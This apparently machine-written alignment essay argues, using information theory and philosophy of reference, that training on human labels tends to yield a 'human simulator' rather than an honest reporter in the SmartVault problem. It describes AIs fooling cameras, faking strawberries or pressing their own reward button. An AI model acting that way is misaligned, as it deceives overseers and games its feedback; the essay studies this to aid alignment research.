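# Why tracing the causes of human labels tends to select a human-belief variable

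## What fixes the meaning of a human answer inside a predictor

A model that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show may come to represent facts that never appear on any sensor. Eliciting latent knowledge is the AI alignment problem of getting the model to state those facts in reply to ordinary questions. The obvious method is to train it on answers from people, but this works only if the words in the answers become linked to the right representations inside the model. That condition raises an old question in the philosophy of language about what makes a word stand for one thing rather than another. One answer is that a word stands for whatever causes people to use it as they do. Applying this answer to a trained model is awkward because the most immediate cause of a person saying that a diamond is in a vault is the person's belief that it is there, and that belief can be false.

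### The SmartVault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions whose forecast footage scores best.

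The problem arises when plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One such plan may leave the diamond on its pedestal, while another may end with the diamond gone and a convincing picture of it in front of the lens. The two outcomes look the same on camera, but the predictor should represent them differently. Christiano and colleagues argue that if it predicts the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in its model of what is going on. They would like to find out about the tampering by asking the predictor.

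The reporter, the part that answers questions, is a second output on the same model. It shares the computation that works out what is happening in the vault, and it learns from questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" paired with people's answers, which are the labels. People label only scenes they can follow, in which a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy scenes will also answer truthfully about hard ones.

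To find out what else training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. People have their own network, with different variables. A person might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space that gives what is there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches these points for the diamond and converts its position into the person's terms, so it answers from what the predictor represents as true. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It runs the inference that a person would run on them, and answers with what a human would believe after seeing the same footage.

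Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the lens, showing a picture of the diamond on its pedestal, and takes the real one. The predictor represents the theft, so the direct translator answers "no", while the human simulator answers "yes". The two reporters always agreed in the easy scenes, so both fit the training data perfectly as long as the labellers made no mistakes. An AI that chose its plans by the human simulator's answers would do as well by fooling the camera as by guarding the diamond.

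### From the fact to the label

A label comes at the end of a causal chain. There is a fact about the vault (F), the fact affects what the camera shows the labeller (O, for observation), the labeller forms a belief (B), and the belief produces an answer (A):

F → O → B → A

| Scene | F | O | B | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | diamond present | diamond on pedestal | present | yes | yes |
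| Robber takes it in plain view | diamond absent | empty pedestal | absent | no | no |
| Robber covers the lens, then takes it | diamond absent | diamond on pedestal | present | no | yes |

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an earlier essay that Christiano and colleagues cite, gives an example with the same structure. To teach an AI the concept of a strawberry, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of its webcam, and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The chain that leads to the button press begins at a strawberry farm and runs through the strawberry, its journey to the pedestal, the second person's sight of it and the second person's judgement. Concepts located at several of these points would sort the training examples well, including "things that come from strawberry farms" and "things that make the second person think of a strawberry".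 The four-letter chain is likewise a selection from a longer one. Because facts have causes too, F has rivals on both sides, of which B matters most here.

B covers both the beliefs labellers actually formed and the beliefs they would form about new footage, which are easy to confuse. When a labeller watched a recording and typed "yes", a particular belief caused that label. No such belief exists for a scene that nobody has labelled, and the human simulator computes what a labeller would believe on seeing the footage. A search for the causes of the training labels can find only actual beliefs, since a belief that nobody formed has caused nothing. To answer a question about a new scene, one has to treat the actual and hypothetical beliefs as values of a single variable, the output of the same human inference on different footage. F also needs a step from old scenes to new ones, though it seems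 a smaller one, because the diamond is either in the vault or not, regardless of whether anybody looks.

### Causal theories of reference

Training a reporter on labels is a bit like teaching someone a word by pointing. The forum post *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* treats labelled examples as an attempt to point at something the AI then has to find. Philosophers have worked out an account of how people can successfully point at or name something even when they know very little about it.

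In *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970, Kripke attacked the older view that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker attaches to it. One of his examples was the logician Kurt Gödel, whom many people know only as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that an unknown man, Schmidt, had really done the work and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. If the description determined whom the name refers to, these people would have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke thinks it plain that they would be talking about Gödel and would be wrong about him.

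Kripke's alternative begins with a baptism, in which someone names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Other people then pass the name on. A speaker who has heard the name "Feynman" and can say only that he is a famous physicist still refers to Feynman, because a chain of communication leads back to him, even if the speaker doesn't remember any of its links.

*The Meaning of "Meaning"* (Putnam, 1975) makes a parallel case for words such as "water". Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which nobody could tell from water in ordinary conditions. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have found the difference, and an Earth speaker and a Twin Earth double might have had all the same thoughts about what they called "water". Yet Putnam holds that the Earth speaker's word applied to H2O and the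 double's to XYZ. On his account, a speaker points at a sample of liquid, and the word then covers whatever is the same liquid as the sample, though finding out what counts as the same may take an indefinite amount of science. People can therefore misapply their own words. If Archimedes had called a piece of metal gold because it passed every test he had, but its hidden structure differed from that of ordinary gold, he would have been mistaken, rather than using "gold" correctly in a looser, ancient sense.

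### A rule for a machine

In a footnote, Kripke describes a case very close to what a machine would need. The astronomer Le Verrier inferred from discrepancies in the orbits of other planets that some planet was disturbing them, and (if the story is right) he named it "Neptune" before anybody had seen it. The name referred to whatever caused the discrepancies. Causal-explanatory reference-fixing generalises this, so that a term refers to whatever causes and best explains people's use of it. For a reporter, the labels correspond to the orbital discrepancies and the predictor's causal model to the sky. The rule is then roughly as follows.

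1. For every labelled scene, infer the values of the variables in the predictor's causal model. Include variables that one can build out of others, as "the diamond is in the vault" is built out of facts about points in space.
2. Keep the variables that lie on a causal path to the labels.
3. Score each of them by how well it explains the labels over all the scenes, and take the best.
4. When somebody asks the same question about a new scene, report the value of that variable there.

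The fourth step depends on Kripke's point that a name keeps its reference even when we describe a hypothetical situation in which the description used to fix it is false. Le Verrier used the disturbed orbits to pick out Neptune, but he could have said without contradiction that if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would have caused no such disturbance. In the same way, a word that gets its reference from scenes where the diamond causes the picture of a diamond can keep that reference in a scene where the picture comes from a screen, as the direct translator requires. This doesn't help if step 3 picked the wrong variable, since the word would keep referring to that variable just as reliably.

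The list is not a finished algorithm. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes even a toy version as a difficult open problem. The task is to exhibit a machine that can learn concepts at any level of its causal model, including sense data, and that keeps pursuing a goal about the causes of its sense data even when it could spoof its own senses. The rule also assumes that the model includes the labels, but a predictor of vault footage might not model labellers at all. However, Christiano and colleagues worry about a model that clearly understands the question and still answers it wrongly, and one sign of understanding they accept is the ability to predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case. A model that can make those predictions has what it needs to construct B.

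The rule is attractive because it does not require people to be right about the things they talk about. Christiano and colleagues discuss people who blame flu on miasma, while the AI's model contains viruses. A search for something that fits the people's own account would find nothing, because no miasma of that kind exists. A search for what causes them to talk of miasma would find the virus. If ten people go to a party and fall ill, and their neighbours say that miasma was present, the virus is the variable that explains both the illness and the talk. Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say in such a case that miasma was present. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy and that they would not rest a serious objection on an example like this, since the human theory is too poor to make the right answer unambiguous. Still, the example shows how a word could remain usable after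 people discover that their theory was wrong, as "water" did after the development of chemistry.

The authors then change the story so that a bioterrorist gets the guest list and poisons everyone on it. The neighbours would see ten sick guests and again say "miasma". Here the authors want the reporter to give a different answer, because the usual cause of such outbreaks is absent. It will do so if its word "miasma" refers to the virus, but if the word refers to the neighbours' belief, it will answer "miasma" as they do. So the causal approach can allow that people use a word competently and still misapply it only if the rule returns something upstream of belief. If it returned B, Archimedes could never have been wrong about gold so long as he reasoned in his usual way from what he saw. That is close to the view Putnam argued against, on which "gold" meant whatever passed the tests of the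 day.

The variable the rule returns depends on what "best explains" means in step 3, which has to be defined as a number that a machine can maximise. A natural candidate is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the diamond is present in half the scenes, and a labeller gets one scene in ten wrong, equally often in each direction. Before we know anything about a scene, its label has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. After we learn whether the diamond was there, about 0.47 bits remain because the labeller might have made a mistake, so the fact and the label share about 0.53 bits.

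The second notion is screening off. The belief B screens off the fact F from the answer A when, once B is known, learning F does not change the probability of A; in symbols, P(A | B, F) = P(A | B). Suppose a guard reads a thermometer and phones the number through to a clerk, who writes it in a log. The temperature affects the log, but once you know what the guard said, checking the thermometer tells you nothing more about the entry. If the guard misread the thermometer, the log will contain the misreading. In the label chain, the belief plays the role of the phone call, provided that the fact affects the answer only through the belief. This is a reason to suspect that a score for predicting labels will favour B, even though F is just as real a cause of them.

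Kripke and Putnam did not need a score to settle such contests, because in their accounts the speaker's intentions help determine reference. Kripke says that not every causal chain is enough. The name "Santa Claus" may lead back to a historical saint, but children who use it are probably not talking about him. A man who names his pet aardvark after Napoleon also has a causal link to the emperor, but he does not refer to the emperor because he does not intend to use the name as others did. In Putnam's account, a speaker who defines "water" by pointing at a glass can likewise disown the definition if the glass turns out to contain gin. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) concludes that without speakers' intentions the causes leave reference undetermined, because too many causal chains lead to any use of a word. A labeller who types "yes" presumably intends to say something about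 the diamond, but the rule as it stands takes no account of that intention. It uses only the labels and a model of what produced them, and that model contains both the diamond and the labeller's belief about it, so we still have to ask whether the rule returns F or B.

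## Why the labeller's belief predicts the labels better than the fact does

If step 3 of the rule scores variables by how much information they share with the labels, the rule returns B, the labeller's belief. On the chain F → O → B → A, the fact F can never share more information with the labels than B does, and it shares strictly less if labellers sometimes make mistakes. The proof doesn't depend on the vault or the diamond, so it applies to any question that people answer by typing what they believe.

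### The data processing inequality

Write I(B;A) for the mutual information between belief and answer, and I(B;A | F) for the information they still share once we know the fact. The information that F and B jointly carry about A equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. We can take the two in either order:

I(F,B;A) = I(B;A) + I(F;A | B)

I(F,B;A) = I(F;A) + I(B;A | F)

Since B screens off F from A, the fact adds nothing once we know the belief, and I(F;A | B) = 0. Equating the two right-hand sides leaves

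I(B;A) = I(F;A) + I(B;A | F)

The last term cannot be negative. Course notes from the Indian Institute of Science show that it is an average of measures of how much two distributions differ, each of which is at least zero. Therefore I(B;A) ≥ I(F;A).

This is the data processing inequality, which people usually read in the other direction. Xie's *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for an information theory course, summarises it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". If a clerk copies a document and somebody else copies the copy, the second copy can't hold more information about the original than the first does. Here the label corresponds to the original, the belief to the first copy, and the fact to the second. We can reverse the chain in this way because, as Xie shows, a chain that has the screening-off property in one direction also has it in the other.

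The two sides are equal exactly when I(B;A | F) = 0, meaning the belief adds nothing once we know the fact. With yes-or-no beliefs, this happens in only two cases. Either the fact settles what the labeller believes, as it does if labellers are never wrong, or the answers have nothing to do with the beliefs, which makes them useless as labels. Any chance of a mistaken belief is therefore enough to make B a strictly better predictor than F. Christiano and colleagues make the same point informally, arguing that if the human ever makes a mistake, training will favour the human simulator because it reproduces that mistake.

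The observation O is also on the chain, and it can predict the labels as well as the belief B does. If a labeller always forms the same belief on seeing the same footage, the belief is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information the footage had about the answer. This doesn't favour F, because to predict the answer well from a video, a model has to work out what a person would conclude from it, which means computing B.

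### A thousand scenes

Suppose the diamond is present in 500 of 1,000 scenes. The labeller believes it is present in 490 of those 500, and also in 50 of the 500 scenes where it is absent. The labeller is therefore mistaken about 60 scenes, and in most of them a thief has left behind a convincing picture of the diamond. The labeller's answer matches their belief 99% of the time, and the other 1% are misclicks.

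When the diamond is present, the chance of a "yes" label is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 97%. When it is absent, the chance is 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 11%. Someone who knew only whether the diamond was present, and always guessed the more likely label, would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 99% for someone who knew only the labeller's belief.

| | Knowing the fact | Knowing the belief |
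|---|---|---|
| Answers guessed correctly | 93% | 99% |
| Uncertainty left in each answer | 0.34 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Information shared with the answer | 0.65 bits | 0.91 bits |

Before we know anything about a scene, its answer has just under one bit of uncertainty, because about 54% of the answers are "yes". The gap between the columns is 0.26 bits per label, which is the term I(B;A | F) from the proof. All of it comes from the 60 scenes in which the labeller is wrong, so it averages about 4.4 bits per mistaken belief.

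The variable predicts 93% of the answers, and a model that understands the labeller can predict most of the other 7%. A developer who saw the 93% figure might well conclude that the model had found the diamond and that the remaining answers were noise.

### The cost of describing the labeller

We want an explanation to be simple as well as predictive. "The diamond is in the vault" may be far simpler to specify than "a person who watched this footage would think the diamond is in the vault". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of entries to a contest for solutions, notes that a human simulator performs inference in the human's model of the world and so seems to contain a description of that model. One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would rule out the simulator.

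The minimum description length principle gives a standard way to weigh the two considerations. In its basic form, given in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, it picks the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data D with H's help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the version for labels as a message. The sender first transmits a model, then transmits the labels in a code that uses the model's predictions to give likely labels short codes and surprising ones long codes. A more complicated model gives a smaller total only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description of the model.

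In the thousand scenes, a sender who uses the fact pays about 0.04 bits for a "yes" when the diamond is present, and about 5 bits for a "no". On average the labels cost 0.34 bits each. With the belief they cost 0.08 bits each. If L_F and L_B are the lengths of the two models, the totals for n labels are

using the fact: L_F + 0.34n

using the belief: L_B + 0.08n

The sender transmits the model only once, but using the belief saves 0.26 bits on every label. If describing the labeller takes an extra 10,000 bits, the savings offset them after about 38,000 labels. Offsetting an extra million bits would take about 3.8 million labels. As long as labellers keep making mistakes at the same rate, enough labels will offset any fixed number of extra bits.

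If a more careful labeller is wrong in only one scene in 1,000, with the same rate of slips, the gap shrinks to about 0.0064 bits, and it takes about 1.6 million labels to make up the same 10,000 bits. Christiano and colleagues treat this trade-off as a margin of error. If a training method favoured the honest reporter when the labels were perfect, it would still find the honest reporter when the labels had some small enough number of mistakes. They say that if 10,000 labels were enough to train that reporter, one could clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. For a billion labels they consider a rate of one in a billion, and they think realistic levels of care might achieve even that. They would also count an answer as wrong only if a person found it unambiguously worse than some alternative, so arbitrary choices by labellers would not count as evidence for the human simulator.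 Someone who collects a modest number of very careful labels may therefore never have enough of them for the method to select the belief.

However, the fixed overhead may be much smaller than it looks. Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter could reuse the good model of human behaviour that a predictor already needs. They think this reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. The reporter would then only have to find the model of the labeller and connect it to the question.

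The receiver of the message, however, has the scenes but no access to the labeller's mind, so the belief can save bits only if the model can work it out from the scene. If the 50 false alarms all involve a picture in front of the lens, the model can predict them from a description of how people react to pictures. But if the labeller's attention lapsed at random, the receiver can't predict the lapses from any description of the labeller, and the fact remains the best guide to the answer. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) separate systematic mistakes, which a model can learn to predict, from noisy ones, which it can't. They prove that learnable mistakes turn every sufficiently capable reporter into an imitator of whoever evaluates it, whereas training may still reward honesty when the mistakes are noisy. So 0.26 bits is the most that describing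 the labeller's beliefs could save, and a real model gets only the share that comes from regular mistakes. Much human error does seem to be regular in this sense, since a picture that fools one person will usually fool another.

### The strawberry argument

Arbital reached the same conclusion without information theory. In its strawberry example, User2, the person who presses the button, slips on a banana peel and hits it while a scarf is on show. The AI then receives the scarf as a positive example of a strawberry.

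No fact about strawberries, strawberry farms, or User2's idea of a strawberry explains this label. To predict the labels as accurately as possible, an AI has to take into account that a positive label is more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor.

Arbital also considers a more ordinary error than the banana peel. Some of the objects may be fakes, shaped enough like strawberries to deceive User2, and she will press the button for those as well. The best boundary between the objects that led to a press and those that didn't will then include a model of what makes a person believe that something is a strawberry. The fakes make the labeller's belief differ from the fact, as the thief's picture does in the vault, whereas the banana peel makes the answer differ from the belief.

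Arbital claims that, in general, concepts further downstream should classify the training data better, provided the AI is smart enough to understand that part of the chain. Strawberries affect the button through User2's judgement, so a concept about her judgement already covers their influence, whereas a concept about strawberries can't account for what goes wrong between the pedestal and the button. The term I(B;A | F) in the equation above is what a concept located at F has to leave out.

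The damage comes when the AI starts making its own objects to put on the pedestal. If it has learned the concept "whatever User2 would take for a strawberry", a realistic plastic strawberry will do as well as a real one and still get a positive label. If it has learned "whatever gets the button pressed", it might build a small robot to press the button, which would also produce positive labels.

The error depends on the AI being smart enough, so it could appear late, which makes the problem worse. An AI that knows about fruit but has only a crude idea of people may settle on the strawberry because nothing further along the chain fits the labels better. The developers test it and find that it behaves well. Later it acquires a good model of User2, and the concept based on her judgement begins to fit the old labels better than the strawberry did.

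How strong the claim is depends on what "best" means. Christiano and colleagues suggest that Arbital's "best possible classifier" may mean the most natural or simplest way of predicting the labels, rather than the one that fits the existing labels most closely. It could also mean the classifier that would do best if somebody collected more labels. In that case, the mistakes need not have happened yet, as long as they would turn up in a larger sample.

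### What experiments would show

So far the case for B rests on correlations in data, which can mislead. Experiments support the belief even more clearly, so a model able to run them would have more reason to select the belief over the diamond.

An experimenter who could set the fact and the belief separately could make them disagree by taking the diamond and leaving a perfect picture of it, or by leaving the diamond in place and convincing the labeller that it is gone. The results below use the slip rate from the thousand scenes.

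| Diamond | Labeller's belief | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 99% |
| absent | present | 99% |
| present | absent | 1% |
| absent | absent | 1% |

Changing the labeller's belief while the diamond stays put changes the chance of a "yes" by 98 percentage points. Moving the diamond while the belief stays the same has no effect. The diamond's location still affects the label, but only by changing the belief. If the experimenter puts the diamond back in the vault and lets the rest of the chain run as usual, the chance of a "yes" rises from about 11% to about 97%.

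An AI that experimented on its own labellers would also find that their belief predicts the labels better than the fact does. Arbital describes such an AI testing whether "strawberry" means the fruit or whatever makes User2 think of the fruit. It places a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, User2 presses the button, and the result favours User2's opinion. The test was supposed to look behind User2's judgement, but the AI learns the result through that judgement. Adding a User3 who watches for fakes and can override the label doesn't help, because the AI can model User3 as well, and a fake that deceives both people will earn a positive label. More data of this kind, however well chosen, will therefore not make the AI's rule track the fact.

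### Why selection should stop at the belief

We can apply the same test to the belief. If the AI presses the button itself when User2 sees no strawberry, the label is positive, so the button press predicts the label better than User2's opinion does. Arbital accepts this and says that, for an AI with enough understanding, the best model of the labels will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

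If we add the keystroke K to the chain, so that it runs F → O → B → K → A, the data processing inequality gives I(K;A) ≥ I(B;A). If the computer records every keystroke faithfully, K accounts for all 0.996 bits of uncertainty in the answer across the thousand scenes, while the belief accounts for 0.91. The signal in the keyboard cable does equally well, and so does the label itself, although the label doesn't explain itself. Taken literally, then, a rule that maximises mutual information selects the last variable on the chain that we allow it to consider, rather than a human belief.

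Still, selection would often pick a variable close to the labeller's belief. If nobody has labelled a scene, there is no keystroke for it, just as there is no belief, so the model has to predict from the scene which key somebody would press. It will predict that people type what they believe, except where it can foresee a slip. If slips are random, the predicted keystroke always matches the predicted belief. Describing the labeller's fingers would then make the model longer without improving its prediction of any label.

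If the slips follow a pattern, selection can move from the labeller's belief to a variable that also captures the pattern. Suppose 2% of scenes have a banana peel on the floor, and the answer contradicts the belief in half of those scenes but matches it in all others. The overall rate of slips is still 1%. A model that uses both the peel and the belief reduces the uncertainty per label from 0.08 bits to 0.02. If the rule about peels takes 100 bits to state, the total saving exceeds that after about 1,650 labels. The selected variable is then what the labeller would type given the state of the floor.

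How far down the chain selection goes therefore depends on how predictable the errors are at each link, which is the distinction Friedl and colleagues draw between systematic and noisy mistakes. People's beliefs go wrong in regular ways, because the same illusions and false assumptions affect many of them, whereas their typing errors are rare and have little pattern. Moving from the fact to the belief can therefore improve prediction a lot, while moving on from the belief to the label people enter adds little. This generalisation could fail in a particular case, for instance if a badly designed form made labellers tick the wrong box whenever the question contained a negative.

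Whether selection stops at B or at K hardly matters for a reporter that only answers questions. Such a reporter repeats the labellers' mistakes either way, though at K it may also reproduce some of their typing errors. The difference matters a great deal for an AI that can act on the room. Once the AI can reach the button, there is a large, predictable gap between what User2 believes and what the button records, and nothing in the score keeps selection from moving past B to K.

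### What the argument assumes

The argument depends above all on there being no path from F to A that avoids B. Formal models of labelling often build this in. *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, for example, defines an idealised human's answer as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question and ω is what the human observes. The human works out how probable each state of the world s is in the light of ω, and reads the answer off those probabilities. The true state can affect the answer only by changing what the human sees. Without this assumption, the two expansions at the start of the proof give

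I(B;A) − I(F;A) = I(B;A | F) − I(F;A | B)

and the difference can have either sign, so that labels which reached the fact by some other route could favour F. A common cause might also connect the two. If a power cut both unlocks the vault and scrambles the file of answers, the fact will help to predict the answer even after we know what the labeller believed.

B also has to represent the labeller's whole state of mind. In the thousand scenes, B was only a yes or a no, and the rate of slips was the same throughout. Real labellers may feel a little uneasy when they look at a fake, and may press the wrong key more often when they are uneasy. If so, then among the scenes where the labeller leans towards "present", the fact still carries some information about the answer, and a yes-or-no belief fails to screen it off. Including the labeller's degree of confidence in B fixes this. B then takes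 longer to describe, but it is still a fact about the labeller and not about the diamond.

Finally, the inequality assumes that whoever has a variable can extract all the information in it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) shows that this is false when computing power is limited. Decrypting an intercepted message can create usable information, even though by the ordinary measure the encrypted text already contained that information. Similarly, the footage in the label chain may share as much information with the answers as the belief does, yet be of little use to a model that can't work out what people will conclude from it. Such a model might predict the labels best from the position of the diamond, and so select the right variable because it knows too little about people. That protection weakens as models get better at predicting what people will think.

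## What decides between fact and belief when the labels contain no mistakes

If labellers never make mistakes, the fact and the belief agree in every labelled scene, and the belief loses its advantage of 0.26 bits per label. The totals then differ only in L_F and L_B, the lengths of the two models, and more labels of the same kind won't change that. The fact and the belief can still differ in scenes that nobody has labelled, such as one where a robber has covered the lens.

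Before the 2021 report, Christiano described this tie as one between two policies that an AI might learn from questions people can answer reliably. The intended policy is to answer honestly, using everything the AI knows. The instrumental policy is to give whatever answer gets a low loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. An AI with the instrumental policy gives true answers only while training rewards them, so it can go wrong on questions where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. When the reward is for matching human answers, the instrumental policy amounts to predicting what a human would say. Christiano's post *a problem and three ideas* describes two models that share almost all of their computation, one predicting how a human will answer and the other predicting the real answer. A fairly small difference in how much computation each needs could therefore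 decide between them.

Christiano and colleagues don't worry about reporters with arbitrary exceptions, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it outputs "banana". They expect any realistic preference for simple models to exclude those. The human simulator has no arbitrary exceptions, so excluding it takes a more specific argument about the complexity or computation it requires.

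### Which reporter is shorter to describe

One way to break a tie is to add a penalty to the loss, such as a measure of the reporter's complexity. Training then minimises the sum of the reporter's errors and the penalty. If neither reporter makes errors, training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity should seemingly favour the direct translator. The human simulator must contain the human's whole model of the world, a procedure for reasoning with it, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Christiano and colleagues suggest increasing this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. A translator needs very few definitions for that question, while a simulator still needs the entire human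 model to answer it well.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends on the human's model, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes, but the translator's length has no obvious upper limit. Suppose somebody asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator has to specify which arrangements of bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify how molecules make up bodies, and a predictor that represents atoms or fields requires further layers of definition. Eventually the translator becomes longer than the simulator, even for that one question.

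Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and explain the changing totals by objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. To report whether an object is present, the translator must encode the object's pattern of cells. A pattern in a 3-by-3 square takes at most nine bits to write down, but one that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square could take a million. The human theory of the larger object may still be little more than "it moves in a straight line at this speed". They estimate that the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern, while the length of the human model grows more slowly.

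This shows that the penalty can fail, but not that it usually would. A large pattern made of repeated parts has a short description, and the paper acknowledges that the physics example can't go on forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. But it also says that the inner workings of existing deep learning models already look complicated enough for translation to be long.

Some entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest tried to avoid penalising the translator's full length all at once by training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and penalising only the change from one reporter to the next. The first predictor might be simple enough for direct translation to be the shortest option. After that, a small update would keep the reporter honest, whereas switching to simulation would require adding a whole human model. The Alignment Research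 Center replies that a predictor might acquire a second way of predicting, such as tracking moving objects in the Game of Life as well as cells. An honest reporter would then need a complete new translation for the second method, however little the predictor relied on it at first. Adding a human simulator for that part could be shorter, so training might end with a reporter that is honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

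### Which reporter is faster

A penalty on computation time might also favor the direct translator. The human simulator has to run human inference on the footage to answer even one question, while the direct translator might only have to look up the answer. Again, the translator could lose this advantage if the predictor is large. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may need to process a great many of them, which is slow even if each step is fast.

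This would settle the matter if the simulator always took the same time. But a simulator that reasons as well as it can from the footage may face very hard inference problems. The translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done to forecast the footage, so the time it saves might grow with the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues answer that the training scenes might not contain hard enough problems. If people's inferences about those scenes are easy to reproduce, the simulator's running time is again roughly constant, and a large enough predictor makes the translator slower than the simulator. No reporter can recover the original text of an encrypted message in a reasonable time, but a scene showing one doesn't help the translator, because the predictor can't decrypt the message either. In a useful scene, the predictor would already have solved a hard problem to forecast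 the footage, the answer to the question would depend on the solution, a labeller would know the right answer anyway, and the simulator would have no shortcut.

They nevertheless say that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the others. Whatever scenes the developers collect, the human simulator's length can't exceed roughly the size of the human model, but its running time has no such limit, so they can't rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough speed advantage. They would also accept a result in which the fastest reporter uses direct translation as one step among others. Training would then have found the translation, and they think that would deal with the hardest part of the problem.

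Comparing answers across scenes might make simulation slower still. In one of their examples, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. If the plan repeatedly accesses one location in memory, however, this can corrupt the camera. The predictor therefore puts the chance of tampering at 49%, but people don't see that the memory access matters and still put it at 1%. The diamond will look safe in about half of these cases. A human simulator divides them evenly between the two explanations, because people find them equally likely. It reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but almost never reports both, whereas independent events this frequent would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence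 in 1%, which creates no such conflict.

Developers could penalise the suspicious pattern, but a dishonest reporter might learn to remove it. To do so, it would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model of intermediate size might find the same errors with much less computation, but they say their general case against such checks is far from conclusive.

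### When the predictor already models the labeller

The simulator takes far fewer bits to describe if the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people, because the description then needs little more than that model's location. Picking out one component among a million takes about 20 bits, compared with the 10,000 bits that the earlier example allowed for describing a labeller. The fact may take just as few bits if the predictor has a single variable for whether the diamond is in the vault. But if that fact is spread over billions of points in space, while a labeller's belief is available as a single output, a preference for short descriptions favours the belief.

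Developers might respond by hiding the predictor's model of people from the reporter. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, since the reporter could build its own human model, and even that might be shorter than a direct translation. Another proposal was to penalise any reporter whose inner workings help somebody else predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replies that training could find a scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers but is useless for any other prediction. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but if the unscrambled version is much shorter and faster than direct translation, the scrambled one can still be shorter and faster too.

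### What feedback alone can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove what follows from the feedback itself, without considering length or speed. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and the utilities that score them. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable when it decides. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody records it. The developers therefore can't score answers against it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

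An agent, in their sense, is a rule that supplies a policy for every change in the environment's probabilities. It is robustly capable if each of those policies is the best available. Suppose the weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the AI's score depends on readings from another station. A robustly capable AI that learns of the fault will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

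They define honesty using the agent's own model, which may differ from the true diagram of the environment. If the agent observes o, then the answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest when

P_agent(Y = y | o) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

Here P_agent is probability according to the agent's model, so an honest answer is the agent's best guess. A truthful answer is a correct one. A football referee who relies on linesmen with a 99% success rate will occasionally repeat a mistaken call, and is then honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful policies are the same for a capable enough agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty, if the developers could always recognise a true answer.

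In practice an evaluator scores the answers, and the best it can do is reward those that match its own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a category that includes the human simulator. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake when its most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent observes in some training situation. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes such a mistake, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This follows because the agent earns reward by matching the evaluator, so wherever the likely verdict and the likely truth differ, the best policy gives an answer that the agent itself takes to be false.

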